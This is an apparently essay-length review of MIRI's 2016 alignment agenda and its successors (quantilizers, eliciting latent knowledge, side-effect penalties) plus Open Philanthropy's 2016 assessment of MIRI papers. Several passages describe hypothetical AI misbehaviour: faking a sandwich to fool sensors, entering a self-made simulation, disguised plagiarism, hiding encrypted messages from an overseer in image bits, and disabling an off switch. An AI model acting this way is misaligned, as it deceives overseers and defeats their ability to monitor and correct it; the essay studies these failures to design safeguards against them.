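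KWIK learning gives ambiguity identification one of the clearest success criteria in either agenda, because anyone can check whether the learner has lost the game and count its queries. The open questions are less well posed, since Taylor and colleagues did not say which weaker assumptions would be acceptable. The formal version also leaves out part of the 2014 problem. A KWIK learner queries whether the happy figures are human only if one of its hypotheses already makes that distinction, whereas Soares and Fallenstein wanted a way to find the neglected dimension. They also hoped that a system would identify which ambiguities matter, but if a KWIK learner's hypotheses disagreed about whether people care if there is a breeze, it would query that too.

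### Imitating a trusted person

An AI system could always try to do what a trusted person would do if given time to think, instead of consulting a person only about unclear cases. Taylor and colleagues argue that if the system did this well, the outcome would be no worse than if that person had the system's abilities. They wanted a measurable score that rises as the imitation improves but doesn't reward shortcuts, such as operating on the person's brain to find out what they would do.

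In their formal version, a system $A$ has questions $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a particular person's answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and must answer new questions as that person might. They ask how to train $A$ with "some sort of statistical guarantee that it eventually robustly generates good answers".

The set-up is clear, but the guarantee is vague because the problem statement does not specify how soon the answers must become good, how rare bad ones must be, or how different the new questions may be from the old ones. "Good" could also mean either what the person would answer or what the person would accept on reflection. If the person answers 10% of questions wrongly, a perfect imitator does too. A system that always gave an answer the person would accept on reflection would be more useful but a worse imitator.

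One possible method trains a second system, $B$, to tell $A$'s answers from the person's, and trains $A$ to fool it. If $B$ can check grammar but not content, $A$ learns to write grammatical nonsense. In her talk, Taylor asked whether $B$ has to be smarter than $A$, and if so, by how much.

Another method, the variational autoencoder, led to a more precise question. Taylor and colleagues point out that it can efficiently imitate only "reversible" procedures, roughly those whose hidden steps one can recover from the result. Multiplying two large primes is not reversible, because finding the primes from their product is very slow, but if the training data also include one of the primes, finding the other takes a single division. Taylor and colleagues ask which tasks reversible models can perform and whether extra information can make other tasks reversible.

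Theorists have since studied a related problem in which a question has several correct answers but each demonstration shows only one. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes a simple case with one input and three possible answers. An answer is correct at least as often as demonstrators give it, so if the most common answer makes up 60% of the demonstrations, always repeating it is wrong at most 40% of the time. Any correct answer counts as good in this result, and the learner does not have to reproduce the demonstrators' mix of answers. The 2024 result on asking a mentor is closer to what Taylor and colleagues wanted, since it compares the learner with a particular person and covers every round. But its learner chooses from a finite list of actions rather than writing answers in ordinary language.

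The problem of human imitation is mostly formalized but has no success criterion, and its fidelity is also uncertain. Taylor and colleagues doubted that imitation would work for tasks like designing a new jet engine, because a system might need to model the engineer's psychology in detail, which could be harder than learning engineering. Language models start by learning to predict human text, but developers then train them in other ways, so their success at hard tasks does not show how far imitation alone can go.

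### Choosing at random from the best one percent

Even a well-chosen goal can be dangerous if an AI system pursues it as hard as possible. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system whose goal is to make only 1,000 paperclips, and which uses every available resource to make sure it has made 1,000. A mild optimizer would stop once it had met the goal well enough.

A system that accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 99.9% chance of success, can still choose an extreme plan, because making as many paperclips as physically possible is also good enough.

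When MIRI announced Taylor's paper in November 2015, it quoted her example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Her alternative is the quantilizer, which starts from a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their original probabilities. With $q=1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it comes closer to choosing the best action.

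The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let $c(a)\ge 0$ be a cost of action $a$ that the designers left out of the utility function. The quantilizer's probability of taking any action is at most $\gamma(a)/q$, so

$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\ \le\ \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)\ =\ \frac1q\,E_\gamma[c]$$

With $q=0.01$, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely trading plans, and one of them would do $1 million of damage. A random plan has an expected cost of $100. If the harmful plan is also the most profitable, a maximizer always picks it, while a quantilizer picks at random from the best 100 plans and has an expected cost of $10,000, exactly the limit.

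The designers only need to know that the cost is low on average for the base distribution, not what the cost is. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this when people provide the examples. People may forget to mention some failures, but they should remember to rule out mistakes they often make. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy if the hidden cost is the worst one consistent with that low average.

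The method works less well when plans drawn from the base distribution rarely accomplish the task. If only one in a million ordinary plans would cure a disease, $q$ has to be around one in a million before the system is likely to choose a cure, and the limit on cost rises to a million times the average. Long tasks are also a problem, because if the system separately picks from the top 1% at each of ten steps, some sequences of actions can become $100^{10}$ times as likely as they were under the base distribution.

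*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to environments with many steps and finitely many states, and gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to agents with faulty reward sensors. In its example, a robot's sensor reads too high in the shower, so a robot that maximized its observed reward would stay there. A quantilizing robot picks at random among many places with high readings, and the paper proves a limit on its average loss of reward.

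In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. Lowering $q$ may seem to improve results until the system suddenly fails. They also point out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilizers. Writing and running a powerful optimizer could be one of the actions in its top 1%.

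The parameter $q$ therefore measures only how selectively a system chooses from a particular list of actions. It is not a general measure of how hard the system optimizes, because a single action on the list may involve a huge amount of further optimization. Taylor and colleagues admitted that "it is not yet clear how to measure optimization", so they could not say how to penalize too much of it. They suggested a practical test instead, a set of video games with exploitable bugs, in which a good method would score highly without exploiting them.

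Quantilization has an exact definition and a checkable proof, but mild optimization still lacks a formal statement and a general success criterion. The theorem fits the informal problem well for tasks that people already do safely and fairly well, because a sample of their behavior is a reasonable base distribution. But the 2016 agenda was about systems far more capable than people, and for tasks that no person could do, the guarantee is either very weak or depends on a base distribution that nobody knows how to construct.

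## Oversight, side effects and goals about the world: problems posed as intuitions

Mild optimization has at least one exact method, the quantilizer, but four other topics in the 2016 agenda had nothing comparable. Taylor and colleagues explain each of the four with an example of an AI system doing something wrong, then look for a definition that would exclude that behavior. They got furthest with goals about the world.

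### A sandwich, a fake and a simulation

Suppose operators train an AI system to put a sandwich in a room, using signals from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. Taylor and colleagues point out that a good fake can produce the same signals as a real sandwich. The system could put a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, then trick the person into pressing the button. More sensors would make the fake harder to produce, but a much more capable system might fool those too.

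They would rather define the goal in terms of the system's own model of the world. The operators put a real sandwich in the room and note which state $G$ the system thinks the world is in. A function $\phi$ reduces any state to a short list of numbers, and the utility of a state $S$ is its negative squared distance from $G$:

$$U(S)=-\|\phi(S)-\phi(G)\|^2$$

Suppose $\phi$ gives a single number, which is 0 for $G$, 1 for another state with a real sandwich and 5 for the state with the fake. The real sandwich then has a utility of −1 and the fake −25. Taylor and colleagues hope to find such a $\phi$ by choosing features that predict future observations well. The real sandwich and the fake look the same now, but if the system moved the camera, it would see that the fake is a flat photograph.

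This method fails in a third state, in which the system has unplugged its camera and scale and connected itself to a simulated world that it programmed. If the simulation is good enough, the system will observe exactly what it would have observed with a real sandwich, whatever it does next. Features chosen for prediction can therefore give the simulation the same utility as the sandwich. Programming a simulated world is harder than making a sandwich, but it might be easier than doing a very hard task.

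Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring $\phi$ to change slowly. Just before the system enters the simulation, it can still see that there is no sandwich, so $\phi$ should be far from its value for a real sandwich, say 6 away. If $\phi$ can change by at most 2 per step, it must still be at least 4 away when the simulation starts. They call this approach worth exploring but say it needs formalizing. The limit also helps only at first, since $\phi$ could reach the sandwich's value within the limit after two more steps in the simulation.

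The formula is exact once someone has chosen $\phi$, but Taylor and colleagues don't define the right choice. State $G$ also includes a particular plate, a time of day and a person standing nearby, and the formula doesn't specify which of these a good state should share. A $\phi$ that recorded only whether there was a sandwich would work, but anyone who could write it down would already have solved the problem. Earlier proposals by Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard define an ideal agent that learns a utility function over states of the world, but there too someone must first supply the type of state and a prior over utility functions.

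The environmental goals problem therefore has a formal statement that lacks one essential part, the choice of $\phi$. An outsider can use the fake and the simulation to reject a bad $\phi$, but no test confirms a good one. Fidelity depends on this choice because it is largely the problem of ontology identification again.

### A copied novel and a hidden message

Informed oversight is motivated by the hope that a person can supervise a less intelligent system by rating what it does. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that writes novels for a human judge. It could copy an existing novel and disguise the copying with a simple rewriting scheme. Even a judge much cleverer than the system might miss this, because copying a book is easier than identifying the source.

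In their second, more extreme example, one system draws pictures of cats and another has to make sure that the first isn't sending messages to a third party. The first system encrypts a message with the third party's public key and hides it in the lowest-order bits of the image, which would look random anyway. Without the private key, the overseer has no effective way to detect the message, however intelligent it is. So no method that examines only the finished pictures can guarantee to catch every hidden message.

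Paul Christiano had suggested training a system to produce a report along with each action. For a novel, the report might list the books the novel borrows from. The report should be as informative as possible, even if that lowers the novel's score. Suppose an original novel earns 6 points, an undetected copy 9 and a detected copy 0. A system trained only on this score will leave the copied book off its list. Rewarding informative reports helps only if the judge can recognize an incomplete report, which may be as hard as recognizing the copying.

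Taylor and colleagues also do not know what kind of report would be enough. A list of books would expose plagiarism, but not a hidden message or an offence that nobody had thought of. They write that much work remains before researchers "even understand what sort of formal or statistical guarantees we would want". By their own account, then, the topic had neither a formal statement nor a success criterion.

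### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), posed a related question much more precisely. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A model called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose forecasts look good. In some of those sequences, a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a false picture. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering. The problem is to train a second model, the reporter, to reveal what the predictor knows.

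People can train the reporter on cases they understand, but two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A *direct translator* answers from the predictor's knowledge of what is happening. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would believe. They give different answers only when the video would fool people, which is when people most need the reporter.

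Christiano and his co-authors study the problem as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible case in which the strategy would produce a bad reporter. The breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong.

In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault and try to fool other people, then uses the operator's answers as training data. Suppose there are 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer who thinks of only three others notices nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer now gives a wrong answer in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter answers correctly in training but would still miss an attack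 based on physics that no human knows.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the known counterexamples and offered $5,000 for any strategy that only a new counterexample could defeat, and up to $50,000 for especially promising ideas. In one listed counterexample, a convincing simulation has replaced the camera and controls, which is very close to Taylor and colleagues' third state. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, of which 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000 each. Including 24 honorable mentions, the awards totaled $274,000.

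One winner, Sam Marks, proposed penalizing a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. In a series of thefts, the thief might take one second to put a screen in front of the camera, then half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. At that point the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator's answer hardly changes. ARC compared this intuition to one in the 2016 agenda and gave a counterexample, a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny change in the predictor but can stand for a huge change in the world.

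Unlike the 2016 agenda, the contest let outsiders write down a strategy, test it against a published list and get a verdict. The question was also narrower, because borderline cases didn't count. Christiano and his co-authors also wrote a toy version in code, set in the Game of Life. In it, people see only the number of live cells in each large block, and both kinds of reporter are short programs.

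But the test could only refute a strategy. Christiano and colleagues did not expect to have a formal definition of the problem until someone solved it, and until then "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". The Alignment Research Center admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" in awarding the prizes, and found that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered. The new question also covers only part of the old one. An honest reporter would reveal plagiarism or a hidden message that the model had information about, but only if the overseer thought to ask.

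### What counts as an ordinary screwdriver

A system can also produce something bizarre that literally satisfies a request. Taylor and colleagues imagine one that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 scans of screwdrivers and 10,000 scans of other things. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also accept minuscule screwdrivers, which are cheap to make. The narrowest rule accepts only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, and the system cannot copy any of them exactly, so it cannot make a screwdriver that the rule accepts. A *conservative concept* would lie between these two rules.

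It is hard to say where to draw the line. Suppose the screwdrivers in the example scans are 10 to 30 centimetres long, with shafts 3 to 8 millimetres thick. A rule that allows any combination within these ranges accepts a 30-centimetre screwdriver with a 3-millimetre shaft, which may resemble none of the examples and may bend in use. To exclude it, the designers need to know which combinations matter.

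Existing methods had similar trouble. One could have the system make whatever a classifier labels a screwdriver with the most confidence, but classifiers are easy to fool. Jessica Taylor's 2016 talk, which MIRI published, describes a classifier that labeled a picture a panda with 57% confidence, then a gibbon with 99% confidence after the picture was slightly altered. One could instead require screwdrivers that a second system cannot tell from the originals, but this may be impossible if the first system doesn't have exactly the same shades of paint.

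The most precise suggestion in the agenda is to count only cases that are unambiguously positive. In MIRI's example, a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and sees the family cat. A robot built to identify ambiguity asks whether cats are food, while a conservative one assumes they are not. With KWIK learning, "unambiguous" could mean that all the remaining hypotheses agree. This definition is exact, but it has KWIK learning's main weakness, since the hypotheses can all agree and be wrong.

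Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether conservative concepts are "a natural kind", meaning a category with a common nature that researchers could discover. If they are not, different tasks may need different cut-offs. The general problem had no formal statement or success criterion, and it may have no single correct formalization.

### Building a house with little impact

In the 2014 box on domesticity, Soares and Fallenstein ask how to give an agent a safe incentive to have a low impact. They introduce the problem with puzzles about how to forbid an agent to affect the physical world when its own memory is physical, and how to restrict it to its own hardware without letting it use its motherboard as a makeshift radio. They add that the agent's behavior will influence its programmers, who influence the world in chaotic ways.

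The 2016 agenda has a more ordinary example, a system that builds a house for a homeless family. It should not tear down nearby houses for materials, but it should let the family benefit from the new one. Taylor and colleagues consider a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to summarize the world in a few features and predict them twice, once for the system's plan and once for doing nothing. The penalty is the distance between the two predictions. Suppose the system earns 10 for a finished house and loses 1 for each change in this table:

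| Plan | New house | Neighboring house lost | Family moves in | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Buy materials, let the family in | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 8 |
| Buy materials, lock the family out | Yes | No | No | 1 | **9** (chosen) |
| Strip a neighboring house, let the family in | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 7 |

The penalty protects the neighbors but also makes the system keep the family out. Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting effects that the finished house causes, such as the family living there. This exemption only roughly matches what people intend. It would also exempt the house's later collapse from a bad design, and it would still penalize spending money on materials, which is acceptable.

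### Relative reachability

Researchers outside MIRI soon turned the idea into computable penalties. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) separates the choice of a baseline to compare the current state with from the choice of how to measure the agent's deviation from it. A simple measure is whether the agent can still return to the baseline, but this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

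Relative reachability counts how many options the agent has lost. If $R(x;s)$ is how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $s$, the penalty for being in state $s_t$ instead of the baseline $s'_t$ is

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Suppose there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline. If pushing a box into a corner leaves four reachable, the penalty is 0.6, and if pushing it sideways leaves eight, it is 0.2. The agent subtracts $\beta$ times the penalty from its reward. With a suitable $\beta$, the agent walks around a vase but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

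Krakovna and her colleagues tested the choices in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. An agent using relative reachability with the starting state as its baseline takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it can't be undone. In another, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent saves the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. The researchers call this *offsetting*, and locking the family out of the house is a similar case.

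The solution is to compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. With this baseline, relative reachability gave the desired behavior in all three main test worlds. The baseline would also remove the agent's reason to lock the family out of a finished house. But an agent that looks ahead to the delayed effects of its building work could still reduce its penalty by building the house without a door.

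Krakovna and colleagues raise objections of their own. Calculating reachability between all pairs of states is infeasible beyond grid worlds. Doing nothing can be a bad baseline. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it. The measure gives every state equal weight, although people care much more about some than others.

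### Attainable utility preservation

The one-step comparison came from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. Their agent has a set of extra goals in addition to its task, and it avoids actions that change how well it could pursue them. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward it could still collect for goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, then its reward is

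$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose two extra goals are worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing. If pushing a crate into a corner changes these values to 4 and 8, the fraction is 8/16, or 0.5. If going around the crate changes them to 10 and 5, the fraction is 1/16.

The extra goals need not include what people really want. Turner and his co-authors generated them at random, and in one of their worlds, five were enough to prevent the side effect. They argue that this works because breaking things interferes with most goals, including the correct one, which nobody has written down.

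The penalty covers increases as well as decreases, so that the agent will accept being switched off. An agent that is off cannot pursue any goal, so disabling its off switch greatly increases what it can achieve. Relative reachability in its original form penalized only losses, and it had the never-acted baseline. Turner and his co-authors compared that version with theirs:

| Test world | Behavior to avoid | No penalty | Original relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
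|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Saving a vase, then putting it back | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The agent needs a model of its world to pass the Correction test, and the version without one failed. Suppose an extra goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on, future points count for 0.4% less with each step, and shutdown is two steps away. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now and disabling it on the next step is worth 249, so a one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1 before scaling. With a model, the agent can compare disabling the switch with doing nothing until it is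 shut down, which gives a penalty of about 250.

Penalizing gains can stop an agent from making changes that people want. The agent's behavior is also sensitive to the weight $\lambda$. In these worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent can no longer pursue any of the extra goals, so the fraction is 1 and the agent receives a reward of $1-\lambda$ for finishing. If $\lambda$ is above 1, this reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

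### When a benchmark stands in for a definition

These grid worlds let researchers compare proposals without agreeing on what "impact" means, and the tests served as a partial success criterion. They exposed offsetting, and relative reachability improved as a result. Like ARC's list of counterexamples, a set of tests can grow as people think of new failures, but passing the tests is much weaker evidence than a proof.

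An agent can pass a test for the wrong reason. In the sushi world, the measure based on returning to the starting state does well only because the agent can never return there, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choices. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scores 0.98 out of 1.

Passing the tests also does not show which measure is right. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five of their tests if it adopted their baseline and penalized gains too. The tests can therefore show that a baseline is bad, but they may not distinguish losing access to states from losing the ability to pursue goals.

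Tuning produced the most misleading scores. For each penalty in each world, Krakovna and her colleagues tried eight values of the weight $\beta$, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best score. That score, which the agent never saw, reflected what the designers really wanted, including the side effects to avoid. The results show that a suitable weight exists, but not that anyone could find it without knowing the side effects. Turner and his co-authors suggest starting with a high weight $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does its task, which requires less knowledge.

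Later work carried these penalties into other settings. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents attainable utility preservation as a way to keep agents from seeking power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses tuning. It replaces the values of the extra goals with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs, using methods related to conformal prediction. This guarantees a bound on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, even after a limited number of trials. The paper does not define those outcomes, and a low rate is a much weaker standard than the "zero significant mistakes" that Taylor and colleagues had in mind.

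Impact measures have come further than the other three topics. Each penalty has an exact formula, and anyone can run the tests, but the problem in the 2014 box still has no formal statement. The benchmarks are a partial success criterion because they are better at rejecting a measure than at confirming one. Their fidelity is low because the agent can only make four moves or do nothing, so they can't test for behavior like turning a motherboard into a radio.

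## How outside reviewers judged the work in 2016

Anyone can test an impact measure in a grid world, but most of MIRI's results up to 2016 were theorems, and checking a proof doesn't tell an outsider whether the theorem was worth proving. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker run by staff from the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, had to make that judgment that year, when it was considering a grant to MIRI of about $1.5 million a year. Its review is the best-documented attempt by outsiders to judge answers to the 2014 problems.

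### Who read what

MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, as Open Philanthropy explains in its account of the grant.

| Result | Subject | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Self-trust in a theorem prover | Two advisers, one outsider |
| *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Kosoy | Logical uncertainty | Two advisers, two outsiders |
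| *Inductive Coherence* | Logical uncertainty | Two advisers, two outsiders |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | Logical uncertainty | Two advisers, two outsiders |
| Logical induction, not yet written up | Logical uncertainty | Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano, after a presentation |

The technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The outsiders were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's program on AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and talked to its staff many times.

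An email that Soares published shows that Open Philanthropy asked the outside reviewers about the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and what the results added to the understanding of reasoning with limited deduction. It asked only its own advisers whether more results like these would reduce the risk from AI.

The reviewers saw a narrow sample of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, partly to see what one more hire might contribute and partly to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped with. Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, and none concerned decision theory, corrigibility or value learning. Open Philanthropy did not thoroughly review the 2016 agenda, because MIRI had done very little work on it yet.

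### An unimpressed verdict and a smaller grant

Advisers and outsiders judged the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the HOL paper as a notable exception. Open Philanthropy compared all the work reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

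Open Philanthropy's advisers generally did not believe solving the 2014 problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Some advisers, however, thought versions of the research could be very valuable, and Open Philanthropy called its own view of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative.

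Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, partly for reasons that had little to do with the theorems, such as MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem. It also doubted its own assessment, because people clearly qualified to judge MIRI's research were hard to find. It recruited only one outside reviewer for the HOL paper.

### Three complaints

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains most of the reviews of the three finished papers. In the critical ones, reviewers complain about weak theorems, unclear relevance and an unfamiliar problem, often in the same paragraph.

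The harshest comments about the mathematics concerned *Asymptotic Convergence*, the paper on predicting computations whose answers arrive late. One outsider thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another estimated a couple of weeks for an expert, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and found gaps in a lemma on which the main theorem depends. In one step, MIRI's researchers had taken a probability bound that holds for a number fixed in advance and applied it to a number that depends on chance. A fair die, for example, has a one-in-six chance of showing at least 6, but it always shows at least the number it lands on. This reviewer suspected that MIRI could repair the proof. Soares admitted it was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

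Other doubts concerned relevance. A reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* found the theorems apparently correct but asked why its properties were the "right" ones, and why anyone should care how a reasoner treats an endless list of sentences in which each implies the next. The reviewer also objected that someone who had to act early could not tell how close the current probability was to the final one. A further objection was that the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially, like $2^{2^n}$, which is about 4 billion for $n=5$ and 18 quintillion for $n=6$. Soares replied that earlier ideals of induction cannot be computed at all, so a doubly exponential algorithm is progress.

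He had no comparable answer to the question of which properties were the right ones. The 2014 agenda had left that question open, so reviewers could check whether the algorithm had the property its designers wanted but could not judge whether that property was the right one. An adviser raised a similar objection on safety grounds, because the definition allowed a system to be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computation.

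Other comments came from people who did not recognize the problem. The same reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* knew of nobody doing "anything quite like this", and after a quick look at two or three other MIRI papers wrote that their authors had "no real computer science sensibilities". This reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area and advised treating the remark with great skepticism. A reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* asked why MIRI had not used a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with smaller total errors. Soares replied that the paper included its example of ever longer runs of predictions about one coin to show that this method fails.

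The other outside reviewer of that paper had read the example and was not convinced. For a fair coin, a forecaster who always says 50% has an expected penalty of 0.25 per prediction, against 0.5 for one who is always certain of heads. By this measure the better forecaster never falls behind, so the reviewer saw no need to abandon the usual standard. MIRI was concerned with a learner who sees only how the coins land and can be misled by one lucky toss. The two sides disagreed about what should count as success, which checking the proof could not settle.

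The HOL paper shows that reviewers can find a project very difficult without finding it especially relevant to AI safety. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and found the paper exceptionally well written. The reviewer's main reservation was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried their method on a real self-updating program. One adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research, because they expected AI systems to reason with heuristics rather than by proving theorems. The other adviser considered it about as promising as other safety research. Both advisers said they were not well qualified to judge the paper's technical merit, whereas the outside reviewer had the expertise to do so and could compare it with earlier work in an established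 field.

### MIRI's forecasts

Before the reviews, Soares had written down how likely he thought it was that outside reviewers would find each paper bad, "meh" or good:

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One reviewer uninterested, one not very impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both reviewers negative |
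| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| HOL paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | Strongly positive |

His predictions were fairly accurate. He expected reviewers to find *Inductive Coherence* well written but not quite understand what problem it was meant to solve, and to say that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored obvious simplifications. He was most wrong about the HOL paper, which he thought most outsiders would not understand. But if the four verdicts were independent, his figures imply about a 50% chance that at least one paper would be judged good. He had also said he would be quite surprised by serious technical flaws, and the gaps in the lemma were nearly that serious. He thought the paper on the grain-of-truth problem was the most likely to impress, with a chance of at least 40%, but it was not among the five.

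Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling alone. MIRI was interested because the simplest ways of achieving the two kinds of good reasoning did not fit together, and trying to combine them led to logical induction. More generally, he said, MIRI looked for "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", meaning questions that might be easy but suited no established field. Reviewers who judge work by its difficulty will tend to undervalue work on such questions.

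Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in comments he wrote before the review. He thought the techniques that would eventually matter for safe AI would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think "Oh I could have thought of that." He also thought much of the benefit came from "posing understandable problems crisply enough so that people can see they are open". By this standard, the two logical uncertainty papers did poorly, since several reviewers could not see why the problem mattered or why MIRI had posed it as it did.

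### Was there any test MIRI could fail?

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless there was much more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the reviews are weak evidence about its progress. Suppose a donor puts the chance of substantial progress at 50%. If a lukewarm review is 80% likely either way, reading one should not change that estimate. If it is 80% likely with progress and 95% likely without, the estimate should fall only to about 46%.

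But the prediction does not account for Dewey's opinion, because he had the long discussions that the anonymous reviewers lacked and was still unconvinced. Soares also said he would have been surprised if an adviser had understood exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty and still thought *Inductive Coherence* had no bearing on it. No published review fits this description. The adviser who reviewed that paper would have had to "extrapolate a fair amount" to connect it with safety, and the one who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* speculated about MIRI's reasons. But an adviser could fit the description only if MIRI had first managed to explain those reasons.

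Later results are a fairer test, and Soares expected MIRI's mathematical intuitions to become easier to judge as it built a record of solving problems or failing to. When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it called the reviews "generally negative" but said that the two papers had led directly to a more significant result. Logical induction appeared the same month and supports MIRI's claim that the papers were steps towards something better, which the reviewers could hardly have known from the papers alone. It does not resolve the advisers' doubt about whether such results would make AI systems safer.

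### Dewey's assessment and the replies

Dewey set out that doubt in detail in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017). "Highly reliable agent design" is the more theoretical part of the 2014 agenda, which comprises learning about a world that contains the learner, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. As Dewey reconstructed MIRI's case, people may be unable to intervene once an advanced AI system is running, and even small design mistakes could be catastrophic. On this view, designers will make many mistakes without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason, so they need that account first.

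Dewey agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying, and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he knew of no case where a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone fix or design one. He thought MIRI's theory, once mature, had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance once he took other research into account. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still wanted some people to work on the theory given a 10% chance, especially since few others would fund it.

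Soares replied that MIRI did not expect most design flaws to cause a catastrophe. He worried about early choices that look minor and are hard to undo, such as how the C programming language marks the end of a text string, which was still causing security flaws decades later. He also thought AIXI was a poor precedent because it combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred to compare MIRI's aims with the basic theory of Shannon, Turing and Bayes.

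Dewey took the lack of enthusiasm among AI researchers as evidence against the program. He accepted that MIRI's unusual style explained some of it, and he believed MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up. But the reviewers had described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, so he doubted that poor communication was the main cause. I find this only partly convincing, because someone can describe a theorem accurately without knowing why anyone wanted it, and two of the advisers had to guess why.

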